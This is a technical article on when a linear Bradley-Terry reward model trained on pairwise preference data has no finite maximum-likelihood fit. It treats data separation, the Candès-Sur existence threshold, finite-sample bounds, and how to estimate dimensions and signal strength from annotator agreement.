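# When does a linear Bradley-Terry reward model have no finite fit? The logistic-regression existence threshold applied to preference data

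## From pairwise preferences to a regression that may have no solution

A reward model is a function that gives a response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgments and then adjust a large language model so that its responses score higher. The training data are usually a long list of comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer.

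In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the response's features. Developers fit the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed verdicts most probable. No such weights exist if some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, because doubling those weights, however large they already are, makes the verdicts more probable. A linear reward model is a form of logistic regression, and statisticians have studied this failure in logistic regression for more than forty years.

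### The linear Bradley-Terry model

Turning verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce verdicts. The predominant one, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and it has long served to rank players and teams. For a prompt x and two responses a and b with scores r(x,a) and r(x,b), the model sets

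P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a score difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the log-odds of the preference, so scores have a natural unit.

In the linear case, the reward is r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of p numbers describing the prompt and response together, and w is a list of p weights. The features could be hand-made, but in work on language models they usually come from the network itself. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model, using what remains as φ, and treating w as the weights of a new last layer. Liu and colleagues give p as 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

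Most developers train the whole network, with a scalar output on top. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the output at the final token of each response. The linear model describes the case where everything below the last layer is frozen, but it still matters for full training. If some setting of the inner layers would allow a last layer to rank every pair correctly, scaling up that last layer pushes the full network's likelihood towards 1, which no finite weights reach.

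Now take n comparisons. For each one, subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred response and call the result the difference vector d. The probability of the observed verdict is σ(w·d), and the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is

ℓ(w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−w·dᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The log-likelihood depends on the responses only through d. To see that fitting this model is logistic regression, suppose the analyst instead subtracts in the order of presentation, first response minus second, and labels the pair +1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 if the second. Logistic regression of the labels on these vectors has the same log-likelihood, with (label × vector) in place of d. Because the log-likelihood depends only on this product, the analyst can flip the sign of every vector labelled −1 and give every pair the same label, "preferred".

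The regression has no intercept, since any constant in φ cancels in the subtraction. An intercept would mean that annotators favour whichever response they read first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) discusses this order effect, which in sport is home advantage. Anyone modelling it has to add the intercept before flipping signs. All labels are equal after flipping, so if software adds an intercept by default at that stage, the intercept alone fits every label and runs to infinity.

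### Overlap and separation

The data are separable if some w gives w·d ≥ 0 for every pair and w·d > 0 for at least one. The separation is complete if some w gives w·d > 0 for every pair, and quasi-complete if every separating w leaves at least one pair tied at w·d = 0. Data that are not separable overlap, which means every direction that changes any predicted preference gets at least one pair wrong.

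Everything else here depends on a theorem that Albert and Anderson (1984) proved in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, building on earlier work by Silvapulle. When the difference vectors span p-dimensional space, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) exists if and only if the data overlap.

The three cases can be pictured by drawing the difference vectors as points and taking their convex hull. Under overlap, zero lies strictly inside the hull. Under quasi-complete separation, it lies on the boundary. Under complete separation, it lies outside, and a plane through zero can have all the points on one side.

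One half of the theorem, that separated data have no finite maximizer, has a short proof. Suppose w separates the data, and let w₀ be any finite weight vector. At w₀ + tw, the score gap of pair i is w₀·dᵢ + t(w·dᵢ). As t grows from zero, no gap shrinks, because w·dᵢ is never negative, and at least one gap strictly grows. Each term of ℓ increases with its gap, so ℓ(w₀ + tw) exceeds ℓ(w₀) for every positive t, and w₀ is not a maximizer. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression*, give this argument for a broad family of models and confirm that ties do not invalidate it under the logistic curve.

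For the other half, suppose the data overlap, and let c be the distance from zero to the nearest point on the boundary of the hull. Take any weight vector w of length L. Some pair has w·d ≤ −cL, and that pair alone brings the log-likelihood ℓ below −cL. Setting all weights to zero gives −n log 2, and a maximizer must do at least as well, so its length is at most n log 2 / c. We can therefore restrict the search to a closed ball of that radius, where ℓ has a maximum because it is continuous. The maximizer is unique because ℓ is strictly concave when the difference vectors span the space.

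If zero is only just inside the hull, the constant c is tiny and the bound on the weights is very large. A dataset can have a finite fit and still produce weights too large to be useful.

Candès and Sur (2018) note in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that the same criterion holds for the probit model, which replaces σ with the Gaussian distribution function. Switching to probit therefore does not produce a finite fit when the logistic model has none.

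The oldest instance is the sports league, where the features only name the team, so a win of team i over team j contributes a vector with 1 in place i and −1 in place j. Ford showed in 1957 that finite strengths exist exactly when there is no way to split the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between the two. An undefeated team violates this condition, and its estimated strength is infinite. Butler and Whelan derive Ford's condition from the general theory of separation.

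### Three comparisons, worked through

Suppose there are two features, say detail and politeness, and three comparisons. In the first, the annotator prefers the more detailed of two equally polite responses, so d = (1,0). In the second, the annotator prefers the more polite of two equally detailed responses, so d = (0,1). In the third, the preferred response is less detailed and less polite, and d = (−1,−1).

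These vectors sum to zero, so their average is zero. Zero therefore lies inside the triangle they form, and the data overlap. At w = (0,0) each verdict has probability one half, so the gradient of ℓ is half the sum of the difference vectors, which is zero. The MLE is therefore w = (0,0), which gives every response the same reward.

If (−1,2) replaces (−1,−1), the annotator gives up some detail for a lot of politeness. The weights w = (1,1) now produce a score gap of exactly 1 on all three pairs, so the data are completely separated. The log-likelihood is −0.94 at w = (1,1), −0.020 at (5,5) and −0.00014 at (10,10), and it keeps rising towards 0 as the weights are scaled up. The same happens for any w with positive entries and w₁ < 2w₂, since all such weights rank the three pairs correctly. The weights can therefore grow without bound in many directions, although gradient descent eventually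 settles on one of them.

The vector (−1,0) lies between these cases. The annotator has preferred more detail once and less detail once, with politeness equal both times, and has preferred the more polite response in the only comparison where politeness differed. Zero lies on an edge of the triangle. The best weight on detail is 0, and the weight on politeness goes to infinity.

| Third difference vector | Position of zero | Upper limit of ℓ | What happens to the weights |
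|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) | inside the triangle | −2.08, attained | w = (0,0) |
| (−1,0) | on an edge | −1.39, never attained | w₁ settles at 0, w₂ grows without limit |
| (−1,2) | outside the triangle | 0, never attained | w grows without limit, for example along (1,1) |

The case (−1,0) also shows that annotator noise does not guarantee a finite fit, since the fit fails here even though the annotator contradicts an earlier verdict. The contradiction keeps the weights from diverging along its own difference vector, but they can still diverge in directions perpendicular to it.

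The fit also deteriorates without warning as the third vector moves towards the edge. With (−1,−0.01), the data overlap and a unique MLE exists, but its weight on politeness is about 5.3. With (−1,−0.0001), the weight is about 9.9.

This happens with real data. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, fit an ordinary logistic regression to a survey of 659 people about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited the lake, so the data are quasi-completely separated. The software stopped after 15 iterations and reported a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, with a standard error of 602.9 and a p-value of 0.98. The coefficient is just the value the algorithm had reached when it stopped. The p-value is worse, because an analyst who trusts it might drop the most decisive variable in the dataset as irrelevant.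 A reward model would have the same problem with any feature that differs in only a few pairs and is higher in the preferred response each time.

Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, shows that along a suitable separating direction the fitted distribution converges even though the parameters do not. Under complete separation, the limit gives probability 1 to exactly the verdicts that occurred. Under quasi-complete separation, it gives probability 1 to the verdicts on the separated pairs and fits the tied pairs in the usual way. In the example with (−1,0), the politeness verdict gets probability 1 and the two verdicts on detail stay at one half each. A probability of exactly 1 may be acceptable as a description of the training set, but it is hard to believe as a description of how people choose.

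### Weights that run away and weights that make no difference

The MLE can also exist without being unique. Suppose one feature is the length of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the corresponding entry of d is always 0, and its weight can take any value without changing the likelihood. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that affect reward differences. An MLE still exists in this case if the data otherwise overlap.

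Geyer calls a direction in which the log-likelihood never falls, from any starting point, a direction of recession, and one in which it stays flat a direction of constancy. The MLE exists if and only if every direction of recession is a direction of constancy. Directions of constancy are mostly harmless, and one can drop the feature or set its weight to zero. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, handle them by working only within the span of the difference vectors, where the overlap criterion holds without any condition on rank. But if new pairs differ in a feature that never varied within the training pairs, the model's predictions for them depend on an arbitrary weight.

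*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* objects that the Bradley-Terry MLE is not always unique, so direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, may have several minimizers. This objection concerns flat directions in the likelihood. Separation is a different problem that needs its own fix.

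*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives a small questionnaire for which the weights are identifiable but a finite fit may not exist. It asks people to compare an item with features (0,0) to one with features (1,1), and an item with features (0,1) to one with features (1,0). Up to sign, the difference vectors are (1,1) and (1,−1). They span the plane, so the true choice probabilities would determine both weights. But if each question is answered only once, some w ranks both pairs correctly whatever the answers are, and no finite MLE exists. A finite fit requires each question to have received both possible answers. Li and Xu note more generally that a positive definite Fisher information matrix, the usual sign that a design can identify every parameter, does not rule out separation in the observed responses.

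If the n difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ p, some w satisfies w·dᵢ = 1 for every pair, so the data are completely separated. For example, a linear reward model on the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B has no finite fit to 4,000 comparisons with linearly independent difference vectors, even if the annotators chose at random.

### A linear program that detects separation

With two features one can draw the triangle. With thousands one needs a computation, and since the conditions w·d ≥ 0 are linear in w, linear programming does the job. The version that Candès and Sur use in their simulations becomes, for difference vectors and without an intercept:

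maximize Σ w·dᵢ, subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight.

Setting w = 0 always satisfies the constraints, so the optimum is at least 0. If it is 0, no direction separates the data and the MLE exists. If it is positive, the solution is a separating direction. The limits on the weights are there only to keep the optimum finite.

In the three-comparison example with (−1,−1), the constraints are w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, so w = 0 and the optimum is 0. With (−1,0) the optimum is 1, and with (−1,2) it is 3. The optimum can be positive whether or not the separation is complete. To check for complete separation, one can add an unknown s, require w·dᵢ ≥ s for every pair, and maximize s instead. The maximum is 1 for (−1,2), where separation is complete, and 0 for (−1,0), where it is not.

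Running such a check is wiser than waiting for suspicious output, because an optimizer that stops at a tolerance returns finite weights whether or not a finite fit exists. Quasi-complete separation depends on whether w·d is exactly zero, and rounding errors can change the result, so Rusch and colleagues offer exact rational arithmetic in their software. Geyer reports that a problem with 781 parameters took more than three days with an older method but 150 milliseconds with newer linear programs, or 25 minutes with a proof in exact arithmetic that the result is correct.

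The program can check for separation only once the dataset is complete, when the team has already paid the annotators. Candès and Sur similarly complain that the geometric criterion replaces the question of whether an MLE exists with the question of whether a separating plane exists, which doesn't help an analyst who knows only the distribution of the features. Before collecting comparisons, a team knows the number of features in its model, p, and the number of comparisons it can afford, n, and may have a rough idea of how strongly people prefer one response to another. The remaining question is whether these three quantities are enough to predict separation.

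## The sharp threshold for Gaussian features

If annotators flip a coin on every pair, the signal strength is zero, and p and n alone fix the probability of separation:

P(separable) = 2^(1−n) Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, …, p−1,

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. The formula is exact at every sample size. Wendel proved it in 1962 as a result about points scattered on a sphere, where it gives the chance that all of them lie in one hemisphere. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, applied it to linear classifiers, and a better-known paper by Cover followed in 1965. The counting argument underneath is older still. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces it to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

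### Coin-flip verdicts

Each of the n response pairs has a feature difference xᵢ, the first response's features minus the second's, which doesn't depend on how the pair is judged. Each pair defines a plane through zero in the space of weights, w·xᵢ = 0. Weights on one side of the plane give the first response a higher reward, and weights on the other side give the second a higher reward. The n planes cut the weight space into regions, and all the weights within a region give the same n judgments. The number of regions is therefore the number of lists of judgments, out of 2^n possible lists, that some linear reward can reproduce.

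Let R(n, p) be the number of regions, and add one more plane. The old planes cut the new one, which has dimension p−1, into R(n, p−1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. So R(n+1, p) = R(n, p) + R(n, p−1). Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, and the solution here is twice the sum in the formula. Dividing R(n, p) by 2^n gives the probability.

In two dimensions, n lines through zero make 2n regions, so a linear reward can reproduce six of the eight possible verdict lists for the three comparisons worked through earlier. The other two are the list that gave (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1), and the list in which the annotator reverses all three choices. An annotator who chose by coin flip would therefore produce separable data with probability 3/4.

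The formula also gives the probability that n−1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than p heads. Since n−1 tosses produce (n−1)/2 heads on average, this probability falls from near 1 to near 0 as n passes 2p, and it is exactly one half at n = 2p. With 10 features, the chance of separation is 91% at 15 comparisons, 50% at 20, 15% at 25 and 3% at 30. With 768 features, the drop is much steeper relative to n, from 99% at about 1,450 comparisons to 1% at about 1,630.

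Cover also considers examples that arrive one at a time. The largest number that a linear model can classify perfectly has the same distribution as the number of fair-coin tosses needed to get p heads. Its mean is 2p, which led Cover to define the capacity of a linear model as two examples per adjustable weight. The standard deviation is √(2p), or about 39 comparisons for 768 features.

This argument assumes only that the verdicts are fair, independent coin flips and that the vectors are in general position, meaning that any p of them are linearly independent. Under those two conditions, the probability is the same for every list of vectors, regardless of how the features are distributed or computed. Suppose a team adds all the squares and pairwise products of its 768 features. The model now has 296,064 weights, and if the new difference vectors are in general position, random verdicts remain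 separable until the team has about 592,000 comparisons.

The formula for coin-flip preferences also gives a lower bound on the probability of separation for people's actual preferences. Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001, as Kuchelmeister reports, that separation is at least as probable as under coin flips when the difference vectors are drawn independently from any single distribution with a density. So with fewer than 2p such comparisons, the data are separable with probability above one half, whatever the annotators prefer and however noisy their choices are. Preferences that follow the features can only raise the number of comparisons needed for a finite fit.

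### The theorem of Candès and Sur

Candès and Sur calculated the size of this increase for Gaussian features. In their setting, the vectors xᵢ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and any non-singular covariance matrix. A mean of zero is natural for preference data if the order of presentation is random, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of x. The model is well-specified, so the log-odds of preferring the first response are w*·x for some true weights w*. Both n and p grow, with p/n approaching κ, while the standard deviation of w*·x stays at γ.

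The threshold depends on the distribution of a single number per pair. Let X be a standard Gaussian variable, so that γX is a typical difference in true reward between the first response and the second. Let Y be +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise, and set V = YX. Then V is the true reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, in units of γ. It is positive if the annotator picked the better response and negative if not. With Z a second standard Gaussian variable, independent of V, the threshold is

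h(γ) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²], where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

The probability that the MLE exists tends to 0 if κ is above h(γ) and to 1 if κ is below it. At γ = 0 the verdict is independent of X, so V is standard Gaussian and the expectation equals (1 + t²)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, so h(0) = 1/2, which agrees with Cover's result.

The feature covariance and the true weights affect the threshold only through the spread of the reward differences. For a given spread, the threshold is the same whether one feature drives people's preferences or all of them contribute a little.

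### Why the threshold has this form

The proof turns separation into a question about a random subspace and a cone, in four steps.

The first step is to isolate the reward in a single coordinate. Multiplying all the feature vectors by a non-singular matrix does not affect whether a separating direction exists, so one can assume that the features are independent standard Gaussians. Rotation does not change their distribution, so one can also rotate the axes until w* points along the first, which makes the verdict depend only on the first coordinate of x. Flipping signs to get the difference vector d turns that coordinate into V. The other p−1 coordinates do not affect the verdict, so after the flip they are still independent standard Gaussians, and independent of V.

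The n values of V form a vector **V** in n-dimensional space, and the values of the other coordinates form vectors **X**₂, …, **X**ₚ in the same way. The weights w₁, …, wₚ produce the n score gaps w₁**V** + w₂**X**₂ + … + wₚ**X**ₚ, and the data are separable if some nonzero combination of this form has no negative entry. Let L be the subspace spanned by **X**₂, …, **X**ₚ, which has dimension p−1 and a uniformly random orientation. Let C be the convex cone of vectors that become non-negative in every entry after adding some multiple of **V**. Unless **V** separates the data by itself, which has exponentially small probability, the data are separable exactly when L and C share a nonzero point.

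The third step is to determine when a random subspace meets a cone at a point other than the origin. Two subspaces in random positions do so when their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, two planes through the origin always share a line, since 2 + 2 is more than 3, while a plane and a line in random positions share only the origin. A similar rule holds for cones if their size is measured by the statistical dimension, which is the expected squared length of the point of the cone closest to a standard Gaussian vector. For a subspace this is the ordinary dimension. For the non-negative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative entry, it is n/2, because the closest point keeps the positive entries, about half of them, and sets the others to zero. Candès and Sur use an approximate kinematic formula that Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp published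 in 2014. It implies that the subspace and the cone C meet with high probability if p − 1 plus the statistical dimension of C exceeds n by more than a multiple of √n, and that with high probability they do not if the sum falls short of n by as much.

By Pythagoras, the statistical dimension of C is n minus the expected squared distance from a Gaussian vector **Z** to C. Every point in C is a multiple t**V** plus a non-negative vector. For a given t, the best non-negative vector cancels every positive entry of **Z** − t**V**, so the squared distance is the sum of (tVᵢ − Zᵢ)₊², minimized over t. For large n, the average of these terms is close to its expectation, so the statistical dimension is close to n − n·h(γ). The sum p + n − n·h(γ) exceeds n when p/n exceeds h(γ).

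In the formula, −Zᵢ can be read as the score gap that some direction irrelevant to the true reward assigns to pair i. About half of these gaps are negative. Adding a multiple of the true reward raises most of them, because V is usually positive, and h is the mean squared shortfall below zero that remains with the best multiple. The p − 1 irrelevant directions together have to make up that shortfall.

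Kuchelmeister also gives an exact version of the kinematic formula. The k-th intrinsic volume of a cone is the probability that the point of the cone closest to a Gaussian vector lies on a face of dimension k. A random subspace of dimension p meets the cone with probability equal to twice the sum of the intrinsic volumes numbered n−p+1, n−p+3, and so on. For the non-negative orthant, the dimension of the face is the number of the Gaussian vector's positive entries, so the k-th intrinsic volume is C(n, k)/2^n. Putting this into the sum and applying Pascal's rule recovers the formula of Cover and Wendel. When the verdicts follow the reward, the intrinsic volumes of C are much harder to work out. Kuchelmeister found an exact expression for them at any n, but it runs over pairs of subsets of the data and is too unwieldy for a dataset of realistic size. The limit theorem does not need this expression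 because the dimension of the face stays close to its mean, which is the statistical dimension.

### The shape of the curve

Evaluating h takes one numerical integral and a search over t. The density of V at v is 2Φ′(v)σ(γv), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. For fixed a, the expectation of (a − Z)₊² is (1 + a²)Φ(a) + aΦ′(a). The last column of the table, computed from the same model, gives the share of pairs in which the annotator picks the response with the lower true reward.

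| Signal strength γ | Threshold h(γ) | Comparisons per weight, 1/h | Verdicts against the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.439 | 2.3 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 0.345 | 2.9 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.273 | 3.7 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.185 | 5.4 | 10.5% |

For small γ, expanding the formula gives h ≈ 1/2 − γ²/(4π), so the threshold falls slowly at first and is still about 0.48 at γ = 0.5. For large γ, the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/γ, so doubling the signal strength about doubles the number of comparisons needed for a finite fit. In the limit where annotators never err, the true weights rank every pair correctly, so no amount of data gives a finite fit.

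Clearer preferences make the estimation problem worse because they leave fewer contradictions to prevent separation. Annotators mostly contradict the true reward on pairs where the two responses are nearly equally good. When γ is large, the true reward differences are spread over a wide range, so few are close to zero. At γ = 5, only about 16% of pairs have a true difference smaller than 1 in log-odds. A weight vector close to w* gets nearly every verdict right on the rest. The remaining freedom in the weights can then be used to fit the contested pairs, whose number is of order n/γ. The threshold falls where that number is comparable to p.

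The separating direction need not be the true one. With 10,000 comparisons, 2,500 features and γ = 5, the true weights rank about 1,050 of the pairs wrongly. But p/n is 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.185, so some other weight vector almost certainly ranks all 10,000 correctly. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, describe this regime as a joint effect of signal and dimension. Both are needed in this example, because the true direction misranks some pairs and 2,500 weights could not separate 10,000 pairs if the verdicts were coin flips.

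### How sharp the change is in practice

Candès and Sur checked the curve by simulation on a grid of values of κ between 0 and 0.6 and γ between 0 and 10. At each grid point they generated 50 datasets of n = 4,000 observations, with independent Gaussian features and true weights of equal size, and ran the linear program for separation on each. The theoretical curve closely matched the boundary between the region where the MLE almost always existed and the region where it almost never did.

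They also proved that the transition happens within a band of κ whose width is of order n^(−1/2), which is 0.016 for n = 4,000. For coin-flip verdicts, Cover's formula gives the exact probability of separation, which at this sample size rises from 2.5% to 97.5% as κ goes from about 0.485 to 0.515. A team with this much data can treat the outcome as settled unless its p/n is within a few hundredths of the curve.

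In a second set of simulations, Candès and Sur fitted models with an intercept, the term that captures an order effect, to labels that were independent of the features and positive 90% of the time. The theoretical threshold drops to 0.255, and in every run the MLE existed for κ below 0.24 and failed to exist for κ above 0.28. The threshold drops because the intercept alone gets 90% of the labels right, which leaves fewer for the other weights to separate. Kuchelmeister points out that if the fitted model has no intercept, and the features are symmetric around zero and carry no information about the labels, the probability of separation is the same as for coin-flip labels, however unbalanced the labels are. Including an intercept lowers the threshold only when the data contain an order effect, meaning that annotators favour one position.

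The proof uses the logistic curve only through the distribution of V, which has allowed others to extend the result to other kinds of response. *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models* (Koriyama and Bellec, 2025) covers observations that count successes in several trials, which for preference data means several annotators voting on the same pair. When the vote is split, the loss penalizes large score gaps in both directions, so the pair contributes the full square of its gap to the formula, whereas a unanimous pair contributes only the square of a shortfall.

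If two annotators label each pair at random, half the pairs get split votes, and the threshold for p/n rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The team then needs only 1.33 pairs per weight, but it needs 2.67 votes per weight instead of 2. If every vote costs the same and the verdicts are mostly noise, labeling new pairs is a cheaper way to get a finite fit than collecting second votes.

### Guarantees at a fixed sample size

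A limit theorem does not give the probability of failure for a particular dataset. It also holds γ fixed while n grows, so n eventually exceeds any number that depends only on γ. If a finite fit required n > e^γ, for example, the theorem would not show it.

Older finite-sample bounds required much faster growth in n. Chardon and colleagues recall that one general bound required n to grow exponentially in γ, and that the best bound for Gaussian features, by Ostrovskii and Bach, required growth like γ⁸. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, reduced this to nearly the right order. They studied Gaussian features with labels from the probit model, which adds Gaussian noise of size s to a reward difference of standard deviation 1, so 1/s corresponds to γ. When the noise is not too large, the data are separable with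 probability at most 4e^(−t) once n exceeds a constant times (p log n + t)/s.

Chardon and colleagues removed the logarithm for the logistic model and showed that nothing better is possible. Their theorem uses B, which is the larger of γ and e ≈ 2.72, because a weak signal does not excuse a team from collecting some multiple of p comparisons. For some universal constants c and c′:

- if n ≥ cB(p + t), the MLE exists with probability at least 1 − e^(−t);
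- if n ≤ c′B(p + t), with p ≥ 70 and t ≥ 1, the MLE exists with probability at most 1 − e^(−t).

So a sample size of order γ(p + t) is both sufficient and necessary for a failure probability below e^(−t). The γp term agrees with the 1/γ tail of the curve h. The γt term is needed because annotators may, by chance, never go against the true reward, and then the true weights separate the data, however few features there are. For large γ, annotators go against the true reward in about 0.55/γ of the pairs, so the chance that they never do so in n comparisons is about e^(−0.55n/γ). Pushing this chance below e^(−t) takes about 1.8γt comparisons.

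The same condition on n also guarantees accurate predictions, with an excess loss of order (p + t)/n. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) argues that this match is special to logistic regression, because whether the estimator exists is a purely geometric question and there is no general reason for existence and accuracy to require the same sample size.

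A companion theorem by Chardon and colleagues covers the other side of the transition. For p ≥ 70 and n ≤ Bp/200, the MLE exists with probability at most e^(−√p) + 6e^(−p/24), which is about one in a trillion for 768 features. Because data with n < p are separable anyway, the constant 200 means that the theorem adds something only if γ is above 200, and no plausible set of human preferences has reward differences that large. The bound is still useful because it shows that the probability of a finite fit falls at least exponentially fast in √p.

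For actual numbers one needs explicit constants, and Kuchelmeister supplies some. Let q be the share of verdicts that go against the true reward. If the features are Gaussian and the verdicts depend on them only through the true reward difference, the probability of separation is at most 3e^(−t) whenever

2(p − 1)/n + 4.71·√(t/n) ≤ q ≤ 1/2.

With p = 768 and γ = 1, q is 0.325, and the bound guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% from about 7,800 comparisons. The threshold given by the curve h is 768/0.439, or about 1,750. The true requirement is probably much nearer to the lower figure. At γ = 0, where Cover's formula is exact, 768 features need 1,630 comparisons for a 1% risk, only 6% more than the threshold of 1,536, and the simulations at n = 4,000 show a similarly narrow transition when there is signal. Between roughly 1,900 and 7,800 comparisons, a team therefore has good reason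 to expect a finite fit, but the bound does not guarantee a failure probability of 1% or less. All of these figures assume that γ is known, but a team that has only a list of verdicts has to estimate it.

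## Reading p, n and signal strength off a preference dataset

A team needs n, p and γ to apply the threshold to a real dataset. The number of comparisons n is close to the number of rows in the file, although rankings and repeated labels make the effective number smaller. Finding p takes a little linear algebra. The signal strength γ has to be estimated from how often annotators disagree, which many dataset papers report in some form.

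### Presentation order and the missing intercept

The formula for h(γ) applies to a regression without an intercept, which suits preference data because swapping the two responses leaves d unchanged. A preference for whichever response comes first breaks this symmetry and adds a constant β₀ to the log-odds of choosing that response. Candès and Sur give the threshold for this case as a function of β₀ and γ, and it falls as either grows.

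But the lower threshold applies only if the team fits a position term. Most preference datasets have chosen and rejected columns but don't record which response the annotator read first, so a model trained on them has no position term and the bias acts as label noise. Suppose the better response leads by 1 in log-odds, and annotators give the first response a bonus of 1. The better response wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%. Without the bonus it would win 73% of the time. The extra mistakes make separation harder, so an unmodelled position bias raises the threshold slightly.

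For human annotators the effect is small either way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favour what they read last. If the verdicts were otherwise coin flips, this 53–47 split among tasks with a preference would lower the threshold from 0.500 to about 0.499 for a model with a position term. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped and found human verdicts more than 90% consistent.

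AI judges can be much worse. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four language models 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and forced them to choose. The judges contradicted themselves, by picking the same position both times, on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Noise alone could explain the 24% but not the 53%, because a judge with no position bias and independent errors contradicts itself at most half the time on average. Teams that label with AI often randomize the order, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did. This stops the bias from systematically favouring one response but doesn't remove the noise.

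### Counting the weights

The p in the threshold is the rank of the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors, which is the number of linearly independent directions in which the training pairs differ. It can be smaller than the number of features, because constants and features of the prompt alone cancel in the differences. An embedding of the prompt and response together usually has no coordinate that depends only on the prompt, so p normally equals the embedding's width once n is larger than that width.

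Rank also explains why a reward model needs features. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. In a public arena where users compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, the model has one strength per chatbot. The difference vectors have rank 129, so κ is less than 0.0001. In reward modeling, N responses typically appear in only N/2 comparisons. With a separate strength for each response, the N/2 difference vectors would be linearly independent and κ would be 1. Every preferred response would be undefeated, so its estimated strength would be infinite. Scoring responses by shared features instead keeps p from growing with the dataset.

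If annotators' preferences depend on only k of d features, the best possible estimation error grows with k log(d/k) rather than with d, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. This sparsity does not lower the p in the existence threshold, because the fit can also use features whose true weight is zero.

### Why the spread of the features drops out

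Embedding coordinates have very different variances and strong correlations, but the dominant directions count no more toward p than the rest. Standardizing or decorrelating the features is an invertible linear map, which neither creates nor removes a separating direction. A direction with a thousandth of the usual spread still counts as a full weight, because the fit can multiply it by a thousand.

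Ridge regression, by contrast, penalizes the squared length of w, which discourages the large weights needed to use low-variance directions. In linear ridge regression with penalty λ, a direction of variance s² counts as s²/(s² + λ) of a free parameter. With λ = 0.1, an embedding with 100 directions of variance 1 and 3,996 directions of variance 0.001 has about 130 effective parameters. All 4,096 directions count toward whether the unpenalized fit exists, so low-dimensional behavior under ridge regression does not imply the same for the existence threshold.

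### From agreement to signal strength

Consider one pair with a true reward difference of δ. Each of two annotators independently picks the first response with probability σ(δ), so they agree with probability σ(δ)² + (1 − σ(δ))². Since σ(δ) = 1/2 + 1/2·tanh(δ/2), this equals 1/2 + 1/2·tanh²(δ/2). Under the Gaussian model δ = γX, with X a standard Gaussian variable, and averaging over pairs gives

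P(agree) = 1/2 + 1/2·E[tanh²(γX/2)].

The rate rises steadily with γ, from 50% at γ = 0 towards 100%, so every observed rate above 50% corresponds to one value of γ.

| Signal strength γ | Two annotators agree | Threshold h(γ) | h divided by the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.439 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.345 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.273 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.185 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.050 | 1.27 |

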